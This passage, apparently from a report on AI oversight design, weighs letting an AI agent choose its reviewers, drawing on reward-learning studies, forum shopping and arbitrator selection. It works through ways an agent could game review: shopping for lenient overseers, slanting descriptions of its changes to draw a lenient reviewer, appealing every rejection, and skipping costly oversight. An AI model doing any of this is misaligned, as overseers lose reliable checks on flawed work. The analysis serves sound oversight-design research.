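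Barnett and colleagues tested this method on a restaurant-preference task with 21 simulated teachers, whose *β* ranged from 0 to 4. They ran 100 trials of 100 questions each. The learner that chose teachers by expected error formed more accurate beliefs than learners that always asked the most reliable teacher or picked one at random. It tended to ask reliable teachers first, to find out which features people liked, and less reliable ones later, to find out how much people liked each feature.

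### When questions cost something

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, added costs and let the learner act while it was learning. In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. Application papers are worth 8 points, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, averaging 6.6 points, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, averaging 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The system therefore needs to know how much better application papers are, and it can't learn this from a perfectly reliable professor's comparisons.

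The researchers ran each method 25 times on each of 20 such tasks, for 1,000 steps per run. Their learner recommended the best conference about three times as often as a system acting at random. Simpler methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped recommended it about as often as the learner did, but earned less overall. When the learner chose when to ask but was assigned a professor at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

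This is direct evidence that random assignment can slow learning, but the pool of professors exaggerates the effect. One professor answered at random. Another had a *β* of 0.01 and would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 52% of the time. A developer could improve a random draw by removing such people from the pool. Learning from the second professor's mistakes whether application papers were worth 8 or 6 would also take roughly 40,000 answers, far more than a run allowed. The benefit of a less reliable teacher is more convincing at the moderate error rates that Barnett and colleagues used.

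In another experiment, the "teachers" were three COVID-19 tests in a simulated vaccine trial: a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 laboratory test. The learner found the best vaccine with few tests. A system that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average because it paid for no tests, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Charging an AI for oversight can therefore give it a reason to avoid oversight altogether.

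*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) applied the idea to language models. It let each teacher's reliability vary by subject, since someone may judge answers about economics well but answers about music poorly. Its algorithm chooses both the question and the teacher, and it estimated rewards more accurately than methods that chose only one of these or chose at random. A separate program, not the language model, picks the teachers, and it is designed only to estimate the reward accurately. A developer may be able to get much of the benefit of choice this way without letting the AI choose.

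### Seeking information and seeking approval

The learner in these studies has no reason to look for a lenient teacher. In Freedman and colleagues' model, its reward is the true value of the papers it recommends, minus a penalty for the questions it asks. A teacher's answer changes what the learner believes but not what the papers are worth, so the learner can't rig the learning process. The teachers also compare items instead of evaluating the learner's own work, so these studies don't test whether an AI would come to choose lenient overseers.

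The strict and lenient overseers from the earlier examples both approve 95% of correct work, but the strict one approves 10% of incorrect work and the lenient one 75%. Suppose an agent wants to know whether its work is correct, but also cares about getting it approved. The table shows how much variance each overseer's verdict would leave and how likely each overseer is to approve the work.

| Agent's estimate that its work is correct | Variance before the verdict | Expected variance after: strict | Expected variance after: lenient | Chance of approval: strict | Chance of approval: lenient |
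|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.230 | 53% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.088 | 19% | 77% |

An agent that only wants information picks the strict overseer in both cases. Suppose instead that it earns one point for each unit the variance falls, plus a bonus for approval. If it thinks its work is as likely to be right as wrong, it switches to the lenient overseer once the bonus exceeds about 0.50 points. If it thinks its work is probably wrong, it switches once the bonus is just over 0.06 points. A small reward for approval would therefore first affect the choice of overseer for the work that most needs a strict one.

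The balance between seeking information and seeking approval also shifts over time. If the agent is uncertain only about a fixed goal, each answer leaves it less to learn, while approval remains just as valuable. An agent that starts out choosing informative overseers could therefore end up choosing lenient ones.

Even without a reward for approval, the learner can go wrong if it misjudges its teachers. Barnett and colleagues assumed the learner knew each teacher's *β* and that no teacher was systematically biased. Leniency is a systematic bias, and a learner that mistakes it for occasional carelessness will trust approvals too much. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate *β* from a teacher's answers, but their method requires knowing which item is better. They also warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups of people too rarely. Someone other than the agent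 should therefore estimate the overseers' reliability, using work with known answers.

### The legal case for choice

Lawyers have defended forum shopping on other grounds. Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, argues that a choice of courts helps ensure that at least one will hear a claim. People from many Latin American countries sued Dow Chemical and Dole in the United States over a pesticide used on banana fields. US courts sent them back to courts in their home countries, where very few sued again. For most of them, losing the choice of court meant that no court decided their claim. The fact that so few sued again doesn't show that their claims were good, since people with weak claims might also have given up.

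Letting people choose an authority can also help them get around a slow one. An Austrian law student complained about Facebook to the Irish privacy regulator in 2013, got tired of waiting, and took most of his complaints to Austria. Bookman points out that Facebook had put its international headquarters in Ireland, which offers multinational companies tax advantages. If people could complain only where a company is based, the company would in effect choose who judged it. Similarly, if an AI has no say in who reviews its work, its developer usually chooses, and a developer eager to release a product may also want lenient reviewers.

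Expertise is another reason to let an AI choose its overseer. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight note that parties to a dispute want a say in who decides it partly because they fear getting someone unqualified. Patent owners could give the same reason for filing in Waco, but only their side chose the court, and they got a favourable procedure along with the expertise.

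Bookman accepts that forum shopping isn't always good. In a shorter piece, Temple Law School's *Volkswagen and Global Forum Shopping*, she adds that people's opinion of it often depends on whose case they favour. She also says international forum shopping may be less likely to make courts compete to please plaintiffs. A foreign court can usually hear only disputes connected with its country, so the available courts differ from case to case. US patent owners, by contrast, could choose from nearly the same long list of courts every time.

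For AI, these arguments support having a way to bypass an overseer who is unqualified, slow or unwilling to approve anything. Some of the GitHub reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed never approved an agent's pull request. If they reject good work, the users who need it don't get it. But solving this problem doesn't require letting the agent choose its own reviewer.

### Stating what expertise is needed

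The agent could list the expertise a reviewer of its work needs, such as knowledge of database locking, and a program could then pick a qualified reviewer at random. This uses the agent's information about its work without letting it choose the reviewer.

The agent could still game the system through how it describes the change. Suppose one of the twelve reviewers is lenient. The agent has an 8% chance of drawing her from the full pool. If she is one of three database experts, calling the change a database change raises the chance to 33%. If she is the only one of the three who also knows the payment system, mentioning payments as well raises it to 100%. The agent could learn to do this without knowing who she is.

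A fixed list of subjects, with at least four qualified reviewers for each, would limit the chance of drawing any one reviewer to 25%. This works like the cap on random assignment and has the same weakness if several reviewers in a subject are lenient. A separate program could also check the agent's description against the files that changed. A claim such as "I am unsure about the locking" would be harder to check, but is often the most useful thing the agent can report. The developer could let such a claim add a specialist reviewer but never remove the one already drawn.

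### Letting each side strike names

In arbitration, each side often strikes names from a list of possible arbitrators. Egan and colleagues studied about 5,000 disputes between investors and financial advisers in the United States. The regulator randomly draws a list of names, typically ten. From 2007, each side could strike up to four and rank the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined rank got the case.

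If both sides were equally well informed, this should favour arbitrators in the middle. But arbitrators who favoured the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than those who favoured consumers. Firms handle many cases and keep records on arbitrators, while most consumers know little about them. The gap narrowed when consumers hired specialist lawyers.

Egan and colleagues then used a model to estimate what would happen without strikes. Consumers won 53% of what they asked for on average, and would have won 61% if neither side had influenced the choice, a difference of about $60,000 per case. About 60% of the gap came from firms using their strikes better than consumers did. The other 40% came from arbitrators who earn fees only when chosen and so lean towards the industry. Allowing six strikes instead of four would lower awards by another 6 percentage points. These figures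 depend on the model, but awards rose by roughly 5 percentage points after a 2007 rule limited each side to four strikes.

Suppose an agent and an opponent each strike four names from a list of ten overseers. If both know who is lenient, they leave the two in the middle. If the opponent knows nothing and strikes at random, the agent still removes the four strictest. Even if the overseer is then picked at random from the remaining two, there is an 83% chance of getting someone from the more lenient half of the list, compared with 50% when picking at random from all ten. Having an uninformed opponent strike names is therefore worse than assigning the overseer at random.

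An AI has no natural opponent, so the developer would have to create one. The users whom a bad change would harm have the right incentive, but they would know as little about the overseers as most investors know about arbitrators. A security team that handles every case could build up that knowledge. A second AI could too, if training rewarded it for choosing overseers who find faults that a later check confirms. Rewarding it for rejections would push it towards overseers who reject good work. A copy of the first AI would be a poor choice of opponent if it had learned the same preference for lenient overseers.

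The developer could also give the opponent an advantage by showing it, but not the agent, how each overseer performed on work with known faults. Overseers should receive the same pay whether or not either side chooses them. Otherwise they may adapt to whichever side is better informed, as the arbitrators seem to have done.

The striking procedure matters too. When both sides strike and rank at the same time, each may avoid wasting a strike on someone it expects the other to remove. If both do this, an unqualified person can stay on the list. De Clippel and colleagues tested such a procedure on students, using four sets of preferences. Only 26% to 50% of the students played truthfully, depending on the preferences. Between 9% and 27% of the results were poor, meaning that both sides would have preferred someone else or that one side got someone it ranked below its middle choice.

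Shortlisting did better, giving poor results in 3% to 18% of cases, though for one set of preferences the improvement was negligible. In shortlisting, one side names just over half the list and the other picks from those names. If an agent names the three most lenient of five overseers, its opponent picks the strictest of them, the middle one of the five. If the opponent names the three strictest, the agent picks the same person. This works only if both sides know the overseers, and the middle overseer may still be too lenient.

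### Asking for a second opinion

The agent could also ask for another overseer but not discard the first verdict. Bookman mentions "forum hopping", in which a party that fails in one court tries another. The danger is that the second verdict replaces the first only when the first is a rejection.

Suppose, as before, that 11% of the overseers in a pool are lenient and approve 75% of flawed work, while the rest approve 10%. All of them approve 95% of sound work. The table compares three rules, assuming that a program draws each overseer at random and that overseers make mistakes independently.

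| Rule | Flawed work approved | Sound work approved |
|---|---|---|
| The first verdict is final | 17% | 95% |
| After a rejection, a second verdict replaces the first | 31% | 99.8% |
| After a rejection, two more overseers must both approve | 20% | 99.5% |

The third rule rescues nearly as much sound work as the second and lets through much less flawed work, although shared mistakes would reduce the benefit. The agent still gains by appealing every rejection, even of work it knows is flawed.

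Making the agent decide whether to request a second opinion before it sees the first verdict can remove this incentive. Suppose the reward is the average of all the verdicts, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If the agent asks after a rejection, its expected reward for flawed work rises from 0 to about 0.09. If it has to decide beforehand, its expected reward is 0.17 whether or not it asks, so a request is more likely to reflect real doubt about the work.

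The second overseer should not see the first verdict, and both should receive the same work and the same explanation so that the agent can't tailor its case to the second. An agent that gains nothing by asking for a second review may never ask, even when it has good reason to. The developer could reward requests that uncover a real fault, but only if an independent check confirms the fault and the agent can't earn rewards by planting faults for the second overseer to find.
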